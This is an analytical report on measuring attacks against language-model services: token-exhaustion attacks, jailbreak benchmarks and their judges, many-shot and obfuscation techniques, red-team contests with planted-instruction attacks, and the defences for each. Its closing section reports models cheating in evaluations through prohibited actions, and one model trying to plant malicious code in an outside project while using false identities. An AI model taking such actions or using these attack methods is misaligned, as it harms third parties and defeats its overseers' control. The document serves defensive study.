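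The tests in the table used a single GPU and fairly small models. Wang and colleagues also spread a model over more GPUs without increasing the attack. Four GPUs reduced the delay considerably compared with two, and eight removed the threat, but this doesn't show that a large service is safe from a larger attacker. They leave tests on a much larger scale to future work. The results are most relevant to a company that runs its own model on one or two machines with default settings, and much less relevant to a big developer with thousands of GPUs. The *OverThink* tests on commercial models don't show how an attack would affect such a developer's other customers, because they measured tokens and not delays.

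### Outages, slowdowns, bills and refusals

Gu and colleagues argue that the consequences of extra work depend on things outside the model, such as how much spare time the system has, whether delays accumulate and what happens when an answer is late. Suppose a planted puzzle adds a minute to each answer. Nobody would notice if the retailer were using the model overnight to write product descriptions, but in the support chat, many customers would leave before the answer came.

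In an outage, customers get no answer. The cause can be a queue that never clears or a software flaw that crashes the server, and reports of real outages often don't say which. A slowdown can also lead to a very large bill if the company automatically rents more servers when the queue grows. If the company sets a strict spending limit, reaching that limit can cause an outage.

An attacker can also make a service useless without slowing it down or raising its running costs. For example, a planted note could make the retailer's assistant decline every question about refunds. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) describes experiments on systems that look up documents before answering. A single planted document made such a system refuse to answer a particular question. Refusals are short, so the attack would not show up in token counts or server load, but the retailer could watch for a sudden rise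 in refusals on one subject.

Each document blocked only one question and its paraphrases, and it remained unclear whether one document could block a whole class of questions. The documents produced by the paper's new automated method were also easy to detect. But the experiments showed that existing measures of a model's safety did not capture its resistance to this attack, and a model that refuses readily may even score well on a safety test.

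### Defences and their cost to honest users

A token budget limits how much the model may generate for one request or session. It has to cover the stage that uses the most computation. Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work that enters a computationally heavy stage from limits on the results that leave it. If the retailer shortens only the visible replies, for instance, the hidden reasoning can still be as long as before. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack usually still worked under tight limits and used up most of what the limits allowed. A budget of 10,000 tokens would still let a 260-token task use 38 times its normal number of tokens. A much lower budget would cut off the customer who pastes in a long appliance manual and has a real question about it.

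Timeouts have a similar drawback. In the queueing example, stopping every request after ten seconds reduces the mean time to 2.4 seconds and the load to 0.96, so the queue can clear again. But the customers with long tasks get no result, and many will try again. If each of them tries once more, the load goes back to 1.16.

Quotas per user stop one person from taking everyone's share if the system can tell people apart. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker can get round limits on each account by opening several accounts, so they recommend a memory quota for each real customer. The developer, however, sees the retailer as a single customer. If the developer sets a quota only for the retailer, one dishonest shopper can use up everyone else's allowance, so the retailer needs to set a quota for each shopper. OWASP AI Exchange also recommends a limit on total use and separate limits on agents'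 tool calls. A total limit protects the budget, but anyone who reaches it shuts out all other users.

Admission control means that the server rejects or delays requests before starting work on them. At a load of 1.16, a server that rejected requests at random would have to turn away about 14 per cent of them to bring the load down to 1, and 95 per cent of those rejected would be ordinary two-second requests. Rejecting long requests would work better, and *Flow-Controlled Scheduling* cites progress in predicting the length of answers. But the predictions may fail for short, ordinary-looking prompts like those of Liu and colleagues, and they don't distinguish an attacker from an honest customer with a long task. Letting short requests go ahead of long ones removes most of the blocking that Wang and colleagues observed, although they warn that strict versions can leave people with long documents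 waiting indefinitely.

Defences that inspect or change the text have worked less well so far. Kumar and colleagues tested three commercial or open filters, and none flagged any of the planted puzzles. Paraphrasing the retrieved text cut reasoning to 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal length, but accuracy was 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 60 per cent with no attack and no defence.

Some services can't use strict limits. OWASP AI Exchange allows exceptions where a limit would block an urgent function, such as emergency dispatch or medical triage. Their operators can keep spare capacity, as in the eight-GPU test, but have to pay for it all year.

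## Benchmark experiments on making a model misbehave

Unlike delay or spending, misbehaviour has no standard unit of measurement, so somebody has to decide whether each reply is one the owner had ruled out. A benchmark makes that decision in the same way for every model. It needs a list of target requests, which the model should refuse, and an attack set, a collection of ways to reword those requests or surround them with other text. It also needs a judge, a person or program that labels each reply as a success or failure for the attacker. Changing any of these parts can change the attack success rate even if the model stays the same.

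FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, launched a benchmark of this kind in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 360 target requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Half are for technical details with little legitimate use, and two outside experts rated each of these. The other half openly state a harmful purpose. The attack set starts from 67 techniques, such as fictional framing and false claims of authority, mostly adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker picked by hand. A small language model scored how fully each reply complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many harmful details from a prepared list it contained. A reply had to pass on all three scores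 to count as a success.

### What the judge counts as success

The crudest judge searches each reply for stock phrases of refusal and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this keyword judge with a classifier trained on human preferences between replies and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each reply was. They tried eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each. The table shows some of the success rates, averaged over the three models.

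| Attack | Keyword judge | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Translation into a less common language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scene | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Repeated rewording by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |

Translation had the highest success rate of all eight attacks according to two judges and the lowest according to the third. Nguyen and colleagues looked at the final replies from one model and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. These replies contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker. The trained classifier counted far more successes than the language model for translation but none for the fictional scene, so it isn't consistently stricter or more lenient. Someone would have to label the individual replies by hand to find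 out which judge was right.

Timm and colleagues did this for 600 replies. Their judge wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of the failed attacks as successes, but it missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. They count only "universal jailbreaks", which succeed on more than 75 per cent of the requests in at least one domain. With those error rates, an attack that worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent and would not count. An attack would have to work on about 98 per cent to reach the threshold, so their totals are probably too low.

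A judge that relies on an ordinary language model may also fail by refusing to process the harmful text it has to grade. To avoid this, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six judges, uses a model without the usual safety training for the five that rely on language models.

### Repeated tries

Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, a request that it refuses once may succeed later. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

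1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the probability *p* that a single try succeeds is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent in ten independent tries and 63 per cent in a hundred, even though the attack itself is no better.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of repeating harmful requests without using any attack. They put 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. With one reply per request, none of the three judges counted any successes. With 100 replies per request, the language-model judge counted a success on half of the requests and the keyword judge on all of them. Some replies were incoherent or off the subject, so even the lower figure may be too high. Still, a single refusal was poor evidence that this model would always refuse.

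The formula can also overstate the risk, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose half the requests succeed 2 per cent of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 1 per cent, but after a hundred tries at each, only 43 per cent of the requests have succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that making a model's output more random barely changed the average single-try success rate, except at the highest settings, but considerably changed how success was spread across requests. Two settings with the same average single-try rate can therefore give different results after many tries.

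The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of failures as successes, and its errors were independent, it would record a false success on 90 per cent of requests after a hundred failed tries at each request.

Comparing a single-try rate with a many-try rate is therefore meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. *Position* (2025), a paper on faults in safety testing, also lists this confusion among the common problems. It can even reverse a ranking. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack based on rewording beat the fictional scene by 32 percentage points when it could produce up to 25 replies per request and the fictional scene only one. When both could produce five, the fictional scene won by 50 points. (The second test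 also reduced the number of separate searches for a good wording, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.)

The relevant number of tries depends on the system. If the retailer blocks an account after three refused requests, the three-try rate is more useful than the hundred-try rate.

### Jailbreaking

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in training. The first is a conflict between goals, because a model learns to follow instructions and continue a text in its opening style, but also to refuse harmful requests. If a customer asks for a rude limerick as part of a play, the model cannot both stay in character and refuse, and sometimes it stays in character. The second is that refusal training includes too few unusual examples, so a model can answer some requests written in forms it never learned to refuse.

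Some developers have reduced these weaknesses much more than others. The table shows the results for the four flagship models that Timm and colleagues compared in July 2026. The cost is their estimate for finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 hand-picked attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
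| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Experience made a large difference. About 6 per cent of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of the hand-picked ones. Both kinds of attack did well in the same domains. An experienced attacker thus seems to exploit the same weak points as random attacks do, but more efficiently, so a developer could find most of them with a cheap automated search.

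The zeros are encouraging, but they don't rule out working attacks. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the true share of working attacks is probably below 0.3 per cent, but 0.3 per cent of a pool of 100 million would be 300,000 attacks. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims only that the models withstood the attacks tested. It also cautions that the dollar figures measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, and are not market prices.

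Better resistance to jailbreaks in one domain does not always carry over to others. Hand-picked attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model had similar or higher numbers in the other four domains. This is plausibly because the developer added protection specifically for biology.

The best current defence combines refusal training with separate checks. Timm and colleagues recommend screening the input, the model's reasoning and the output, so that a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. If three checks each missed 10 per cent of attacks independently, only 0.1 per cent would get past all of them. But the misses will overlap, because a disguise that gets past one check may well get past another. They also recommend using different kinds of check, some based on the text and some on the model's internal signals, partly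 to reduce this overlap.

### Input obfuscation

Disguises like the misspelt "casino" work because a large model's training data includes misspellings, rare languages and odd formats. A simple filter only checks for particular words, and even a more advanced one is usually a much smaller model than the one it protects.

Researchers have studied obfuscation more than any other technique, judging by one large count. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, drew on 932 research papers and sorted attacks into 507 types. Obfuscation accounts for 132 of these types, 125 of which aim to produce harmful output. A language model did most of the sorting, with 92 per cent accuracy on a sample that people checked, so the counts are approximate.

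Timm and colleagues used at most one disguise per attack because combining several tends to produce text that the model can't interpret. The Nguyen study had the same problem with translated requests. The model didn't refuse most of them, but its answers weren't useful. Larger models might have answered the requests, since they are generally better at less common languages.

Checking the output is often the better defence, because the attacker usually needs a readable answer even if the question is disguised. An attacker can ask for a disguised answer too, but the model then has to decode the question and encode the reply, which gives it more chances to make mistakes. Another option is to check the model's internal signals while it processes the text. Those signals already reflect the message's meaning, so a detector trained on them doesn't have to undo the disguise. Timm and colleagues recommend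 both checks. The retailer, which rents its model, can check the output but has to rely on the developer for the internal signals.

### Context overloading

*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper by Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an attack that fills a long input with invented conversations in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. Language models can learn a task from examples in their input without any change to their parameters, and they can learn to comply in the same way. A few examples had little effect, but with up to 256 the attack worked on leading models of the time.

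The effect followed a power law. If *P* is the probability of the harmful reply and *n* is the number of examples, then approximately

−log *P* = *C* × *n*^(−*α*)

where *C* sets how resistant the model is at the start and *α* sets how fast the resistance falls. The table uses natural logarithms and invented values, with *C* = 10 and *α* = 0.5.

| Examples | −log *P* | Probability of the harmful reply |
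|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

With these values, a test with only one example would find almost nothing wrong. Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training mainly raised *C* and hardly changed *α*. If *C* doubled here, the attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach the same 54 per cent. This would stop the attack on a model with a short context window but only delay it on one that accepts book-length inputs.

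Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length was the main influence on an attack's success. Repeated examples and even meaningless filler could weaken a model's refusals. If length matters more than the examples themselves, a filter that looks for invented conversations would not be enough.

Tests from 2026 used shorter inputs. One attack in the Nguyen study placed twenty examples of compliance before the request. On Vicuna-7B, an older model, the language-model judge counted successes on 44 per cent of requests, up from 24 per cent with no attack. The success rate rose only from 0 to 2 per cent on the newer Qwen3-8B and stayed at 0 on Llama 2. Timm and colleagues also used planted examples of compliance as one of their techniques, and two of their four models resisted every combination. Neither study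 used hundreds of examples, so their results don't show whether the power law still holds.

The simplest defence is again a cap on input length. The retailer could accept at most a few thousand words and, if a customer uploads a manual, pass only the pages about kettles to the model. If a product depends on long inputs, the developer has to inspect them instead. In one of Anthropic's 2024 tests, classifying and modifying the prompt before the model received it reduced the attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent.

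### Business-logic bypass

Testing whether an assistant keeps to a refund policy needs a different kind of benchmark, because the same refund can be right for one customer and wrong for another. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is one such benchmark. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test has a written policy and tools for changing a shop's or an airline's records. At the end, the judge compares the database with the state it should be in. Because it doesn't need to interpret replies, it avoids most of the problems with the keyword judge and its alternatives.

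The simulated customers weren't trying to cheat, but GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed fewer than half of the tasks. It was also inconsistent, and on the retail tasks it succeeded in all of eight repeated attempts less than 25 per cent of the time. If each conversation independently goes well with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* conversations go well is *p*^*k*. An assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time would therefore get eight in a row right only 43 per cent of the time. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so these results are out of date, but a shop with thousands of conversations a day would still need an extremely high *p* to avoid mistakes altogether.

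Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) added dishonest customers in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. In their attack system, CRAFT, several language models use the company's policy to plan how to persuade the agent to break it. CRAFT succeeded more often than standard jailbreak prompts, emotional pressure or threats. A likely reason is that a plausible false claim contains nothing for the model to refuse. Simple defences gave some protection, but Nakash and colleagues judged them insufficient.

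Few other researchers have looked at this route. Iyer and colleagues counted 507 attack types, of which 108 use persuasion or deception to obtain harmful output and only four use it to make a system take a harmful action. None of the six benchmarks they examined covers those four.

The best defence works regardless of the model's judgement. In the toaster attack tree, for example, the lie fails if the refund tool checks the delivery date. Where a check is hard to put into code, such as whether a photograph shows real damage, the retailer can cap the value of what the assistant may approve and send the rest to its staff.

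### Why classify attacks before choosing them

Most benchmarks have been collections of attacks their makers already knew. The industry consortium MLCommons also began with a broad collection. Version 0.5 of its benchmark, from late 2025, gives a system ordinary harmful requests and scores its replies, then applies attacks to the same requests and scores the new replies with the same judge. The difference between the two scores is called the "resilience gap".

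MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* reports that safety scores under attack fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points across 39 text models, and by 25.27 points across five systems that also accept images. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, 35 of the 39 text models received a lower grade under attack. Six of them fell by two grades, and none of the 39 scored above "Good".

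The gap needs to be read alongside the starting score. A system that falls from 95 to 75 has twice the gap of one that falls from 60 to 50, but is still much safer under attack. The results are anonymous, so a buyer can't use them to choose a model. The tests cover only single messages in English, and MLCommons warns that the judge's error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) set out version 0.7 in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, published in February. They argue that benchmark designers must classify attacks before selecting them. Without a classification, nobody can tell what share of the known methods a test covers, well-known styles such as role-play crowd out the rest, and scores from different years become hard to compare. Suppose a model fails on 40 per cent of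 role-play attacks and 10 per cent of encoded ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an attack success rate of 25 per cent. If four-fifths of the attacks in next year's test are encoded, the rate falls to 16 per cent, and the model appears to have improved although it has not changed.

Their classification sorts attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, with four main families:

- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request but keeps its meaning.
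- Encoding abuse hides the request in another representation or format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or take on a persona.
- Composition and ordering spreads the request over a scenario or several fragments in one message.

The first two families are forms of input obfuscation, and the third contains the most familiar jailbreaks. Context overloading has no family of its own, though Maple and colleagues mention manipulation of context limits as a branch they might add. Business-logic bypass is mostly outside their classification, which excludes long conversations and attacks that rely on deceiving people.

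Each attack must belong to exactly one category, which makes labelling consistent but excludes prompts that combine several techniques with none clearly dominant. Timm and colleagues say that jailbreaks usually combine techniques, and they recommend that developers test combinations specifically. MLCommons may therefore get very reliable figures for attacks simpler than those a skilled person would use. Recording each technique as a separate yes-or-no label would keep the combinations, though the totals would be less tidy.

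Version 0.7 contains no new model scores. MLCommons (2026) states that it is "not a Benchmark release", and Maple and colleagues explain that the judge is the main obstacle. Its average accuracy can hide poor performance on particular attack families. Suppose role-play and encoded attacks each succeed against a model 20 per cent of the time, but the judge detects 90 per cent of the role-play successes and only half of the encoded ones. The benchmark would report success rates of 18 and 10 per cent, and the developer might neglect the encoded attacks. Withholding the scores seems right in that situation. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, but its website still lists version 0.5 as the draft benchmark.

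Iyer and colleagues at Palo Alto Networks show how unevenly benchmarks cover threats without a shared classification. They placed three leading benchmarks on a grid of four attacker goals and six kinds of technique. HarmBench tests whether models produce harmful text, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test instructions planted in material that an agent reads. Together they cover at most six of the 24 cells, and HarmBench shares no cell with the other two. Even after three more benchmarks were added, service disruption had no standard test.

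The figure of six out of 24 slightly understates coverage, since five cells contain no attack types. But one of those five is the theft of information through planted instructions, which two of the benchmarks do test. The grid is evidently less clean than the percentages suggest, although none of the benchmarks test service disruption, however the cells are counted.

### Attacks that adapt and the developers' reply

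Real attackers can study a model's replies and adapt their next attempt, as in the October 2025 tests of twelve published defences. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their leaderboard because each one needs its own search against the live model, and repeating that search for hundreds of attacks and requests would take too many resources. They note that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore come from the kind of test least likely to reveal their remaining weaknesses.

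Developers reply that they no longer rely on the model's own refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic in which separate classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs. The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and used language models to generate training examples from it. When the list changes, they can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

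On 10,000 synthetic attack prompts, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. They also increased the computation required by 23.7 per cent and refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. A service with a million requests a day would therefore refuse 3,800 more of them, presumably nearly all from people with honest questions.

Cunningham and colleagues (2026) reduced both computation and mistaken refusals in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A detector that needs little computation screens every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a more demanding classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that the first check adds 1 per cent to the computation for each request and the second adds 25 per cent. If 5 per cent of requests go on to the second check, the average increase is 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.25 per cent. The real system used a fortieth of the computation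 of a version that ran a large classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. On the million-request service, that is 500 refusals a day. If ten of the million requests were real attacks, at least 490 of the 500 refusals would still be mistakes, but far fewer honest users would be refused.

These are the developer's own measurements. The FAR.AI results give them some independent support, since the two models that resisted every attack come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and FAR.AI attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences. However, a model that refused every question would also have had no universal jailbreaks. *Position* lists ignoring this trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions as another common fault in safety tests, and a buyer comparing models would need the rate of false refusals as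 well as the attack success rate.

In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies and colleagues (2026) describe an automated search that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. The search triggers many warnings before it succeeds, so they suggest that developers look for patterns across many requests instead of judging each exchange separately.

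## Red-team contests and evaluations by public institutes

A benchmark can only include attacks that its designers already know or can generate. In a red-team contest, the organisers invite people to attack a system and usually pay those who succeed. Entrants invent methods that nobody has listed. They can also read a refusal, guess the reason for it and try something else, and the prize money gives them a reason to keep going.

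Conditions are less controlled in contests than in benchmarks. Entrants choose to take part, so they are probably more skilled than a typical dishonest shopper, but a professional thief has little reason to show the organisers his best method. Entrants also spread their effort unevenly, so a model that few people attack can look safer than it is. Prizes affect which methods people use. If the retailer paid testers £5 for every refund they obtained against policy, they would find one trick and repeat it. If it paid £500 for each new method, it would discover more weaknesses but learn much less about how often each one works.

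### A classroom contest in Rome

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues describe a small, fairly uniform contest in *Guarding the Guardrails*, from the 2026 proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Forty-eight master's students at Sapienza University of Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. In some of the nine tasks, they tried to make the model produce biased, private, harmful or invented content. In others, they tried to make it break an arbitrary rule in its system prompt, reveal a word hidden there or reproduce part of the prompt's text.

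The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 of them (13.6 per cent) succeeded. The researchers labelled the techniques in each conversation by hand and sorted them into seven families. They did not use the four attack vectors, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Family | What the attacker does | Share of conversations | Success rate | Closest vector |
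|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or presents the request as fiction or research | 51.0% | 15.1% | Jailbreaking |
| Goal conflict | Adds instructions that compete with the model's rules | 45.7% | 11.9% | Jailbreaking |
| Cognitive overload | Adds distracting tasks, puzzles or very long text | 21.2% | 13.1% | Context overloading, in part |
| Persuasion | Argues, flatters, threatens or cites an authority | 18.3% | 14.4% | Jailbreaking |
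| Data poisoning | Introduces false premises, bad examples or gradually worse requests | 14.5% | 17.2% | Jailbreaking; context overloading, in part |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the request | 10.2% | 9.4% | Input obfuscation |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special authority or a special mode | 7.3% | 11.0% | Jailbreaking |

Cognitive overload and data poisoning fit the vectors poorly. The only cognitive overload technique that counts as context overloading is burying a request in a very long prompt. Splitting a request into harmless-looking fragments is closer to obfuscation. The name "data poisoning" is confusing because most other schemes use it for tampering with training data, whereas the students changed only the conversation. The data poisoning family includes many-shot jailbreaking, which is context overloading, and gradual escalation, which is ordinary jailbreaking spread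 over several messages.

No family matches business-logic bypass, because Minerva had no refunds or bookings to protect. A customer's false claim about a toaster would count as persuasion or data poisoning, depending on how the customer worded it. The closest test was the arbitrary rule in the system prompt, which the students broke in 48 per cent of attempts. This is consistent with the idea that safety training does little to enforce the rules an owner sets, but one task on one small model is weak evidence.

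The success rates do not establish a ranking of the families. Even if every conversation were independent, the plausible range would be about 13 to 23 per cent for data poisoning and 6 to 15 per cent for obfuscation. Many conversations also combined techniques and counted under several families, so the families' successes add up to 311, although only 185 conversations succeeded.

Plain requests succeeded in 6.4 per cent of conversations, compared with 14.2 per cent for conversations that used some technique. Gradual escalation, used alone, worked in 12 of 36 conversations. It suits a person who can read each reply before writing the next message, and a benchmark of single messages would not test it. "Do Anything Now", a well-known persona prompt that the students could copy, succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations.

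Giarrusso and colleagues then gave GPT-5 the attackers' messages from 91 successful conversations. It identified 60 as jailbreak attempts, or 71 when its instructions included the list of techniques. They did not test it on honest conversations, so the list may simply have made it more likely to flag any conversation.

### The Gray Swan contest

Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts red-team contests, ran a much larger one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors were AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Entrants competed for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers hid the models' names, which should have stopped entrants from picking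 targets by reputation.

In one scenario, an AI assistant at a medical practice could open the records of 100 patients, and the entrant had to obtain another patient's record. In another, the entrant had to get a sales agent to charge $350 for a vial of insulin when the legal limit was $35. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the entrant succeeded. "Direct" means that the entrant wrote to the agent, and "indirect" means that the entrant planted instructions in material the agent read.

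| Type of violation | Outcome | Direct | Indirect | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breach | Unauthorised access | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Conflicting objective | Undesired behaviour | 7.0% | – | 7.0% |
| Prohibited content | Undesired behaviour | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Prohibited action | Undesired behaviour | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| All | | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones overall, and nearly nine times as often when the goal was a prohibited action. The goals in the two columns may not have been equally hard, so these ratios are rough. Still, they suggest that an attack hidden in the courier's delivery note is a greater risk to the retailer than one in the shopper's message.

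The contest had no category for parameter leakage or service disruption, and it tested agents whose main safeguard was the model. In the medical scenario, the lookup would return any patient's record, and the only safeguard was an instruction in the system prompt not to request other patients' records. If the lookup had been limited to records the logged-in patient could access, or the insulin shop's program had rejected prices above $35, those two attacks would have failed whatever the entrant wrote. The rates are therefore too high for a well-built application, but may be about right for one that relies on the model to enforce its rules.

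Judging may also have inflated the figures. An automated judge made the first decision, and experts from the UK institute handled difficult appeals. Entrants would appeal if the judge missed a success, but not if it wrongly awarded one.

The researchers also replayed attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Attacks that beat the more resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One reusable attack, in which the entrant only had to change the harmful goal, worked for 58 per cent of goals on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A retailer that changed supplier after an attack might therefore still be vulnerable to the same message. OpenAI's o3 may have looked weaker than it was because it joined late, when entrants already had attacks they had practised on other models.

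### Why contest and benchmark rates differ

After the contest, the researchers built a benchmark called ART from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran it on 19 models. The contest and the benchmark produced very different figures for mostly the same models.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Contest attempts that succeeded | About 3.4% |
| Contest sessions that succeeded | 12.7% |
| Goals reached with one ART attack | 20–60%, depending on the model |
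| Goals reached within ten ART attacks | Nearly 100% for most models |
| Goals reached at least once in the contest | 100% for every model |

The contest figures include all the failed attempts, including those by beginners and those that were only experiments. ART includes only attacks that had already worked and then passed a stricter judge. Its rates are therefore a better guide than the contest figures to how often an attacker with a collection of proven attacks would succeed, but a worse guide to what an ordinary entrant achieves.

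The 100 per cent in the last row depends heavily on the size of the contest. There were 968 pairs of model and goal, so each received about 1,860 attempts on average. If each attempt independently had a one in 500 chance of working, at least one would succeed about 98 per cent of the time. The figure shows that none of these models was safe against a determined crowd, but it can't be used to tell a fairly resistant model from a weak one.

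Similar rates are not always comparable either. The overall rate was 13.6 per cent in Rome and 12.7 per cent in the Gray Swan contest, but the students in Rome attacked one small model, averaging about three prompts per conversation, while the Gray Swan entrants attacked leading agents for money.

Benchmarks built from contests also go out of date, because developers can train against known attacks. For that reason, the ART researchers planned to keep their benchmark private and update it from future contests. These rates are all for models from 2025 or earlier. In the FAR.AI tests of July 2026, two newer models resisted every fixed attack, but those tests used different goals and a stricter definition of success, so the difference does not measure progress.

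### How long experts need

Public institutes often report how long their specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. In announcing the UK institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said this time had increased roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The specialists still found an exploitable weakness in every system tested.

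In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reports that the time needed to defeat safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released about six months apart. That is a 42-fold increase, so both accounts probably describe the same result. He also reports that defeating safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with openly published weights were 15 times easier to break. More capable models were not much more resistant, and differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The gains seem to come from work on particular safeguards.

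More recent reports do not show another increase of that size. According to the trade outlet CybersecAsia, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within hours of starting its tests in 2026, and OpenAI added detection systems to the next version. The outlet also reports that Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic claims that an updated classifier now blocks this jailbreak more than 99 per cent of the time. However, none of FAR.AI's attacks on Fable 5 succeeded.

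The time a team takes to find its first successful attack is hard to convert into risk. One team's result on one model depends partly on luck, and a beginner might need months to do what a specialist does in a day. At a hypothetical rate of £100 an hour, seven hours of work costs £700, which would deter a shopper who wants £50 but not a well-funded criminal group. Once someone publishes the attack, the next person can repeat it in a few minutes.

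Experts can also find weaknesses that no list of prompts would reveal. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT Agent by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found two ordinary software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. This would be unauthorised access, and someone testing only the model or only the software would probably have missed it.

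### Misbehaviour without an attacker

The UK institute also tests what models do when nobody is trying to mislead them. In July 2026 it reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its cybersecurity evaluations by taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to complete the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. These tests differ from capability tests such as the one in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), where the model was assigned to break into a simulated network.

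*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, September 2026) reported more serious behaviour. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target uses. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a model had to solve a difficult security challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. The instructions listed the systems in scope and did not suggest attacking anyone else. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 steps per run.

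GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29 per cent of runs. The figure was 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios. In some runs GPT-6 Astra also created false identities to deceive the project's maintainers. This counts as undesired behaviour with no outside attacker. The retailer would face a similar problem if an assistant could not open a locked order record and tried to trick the courier's staff into sending a copy.

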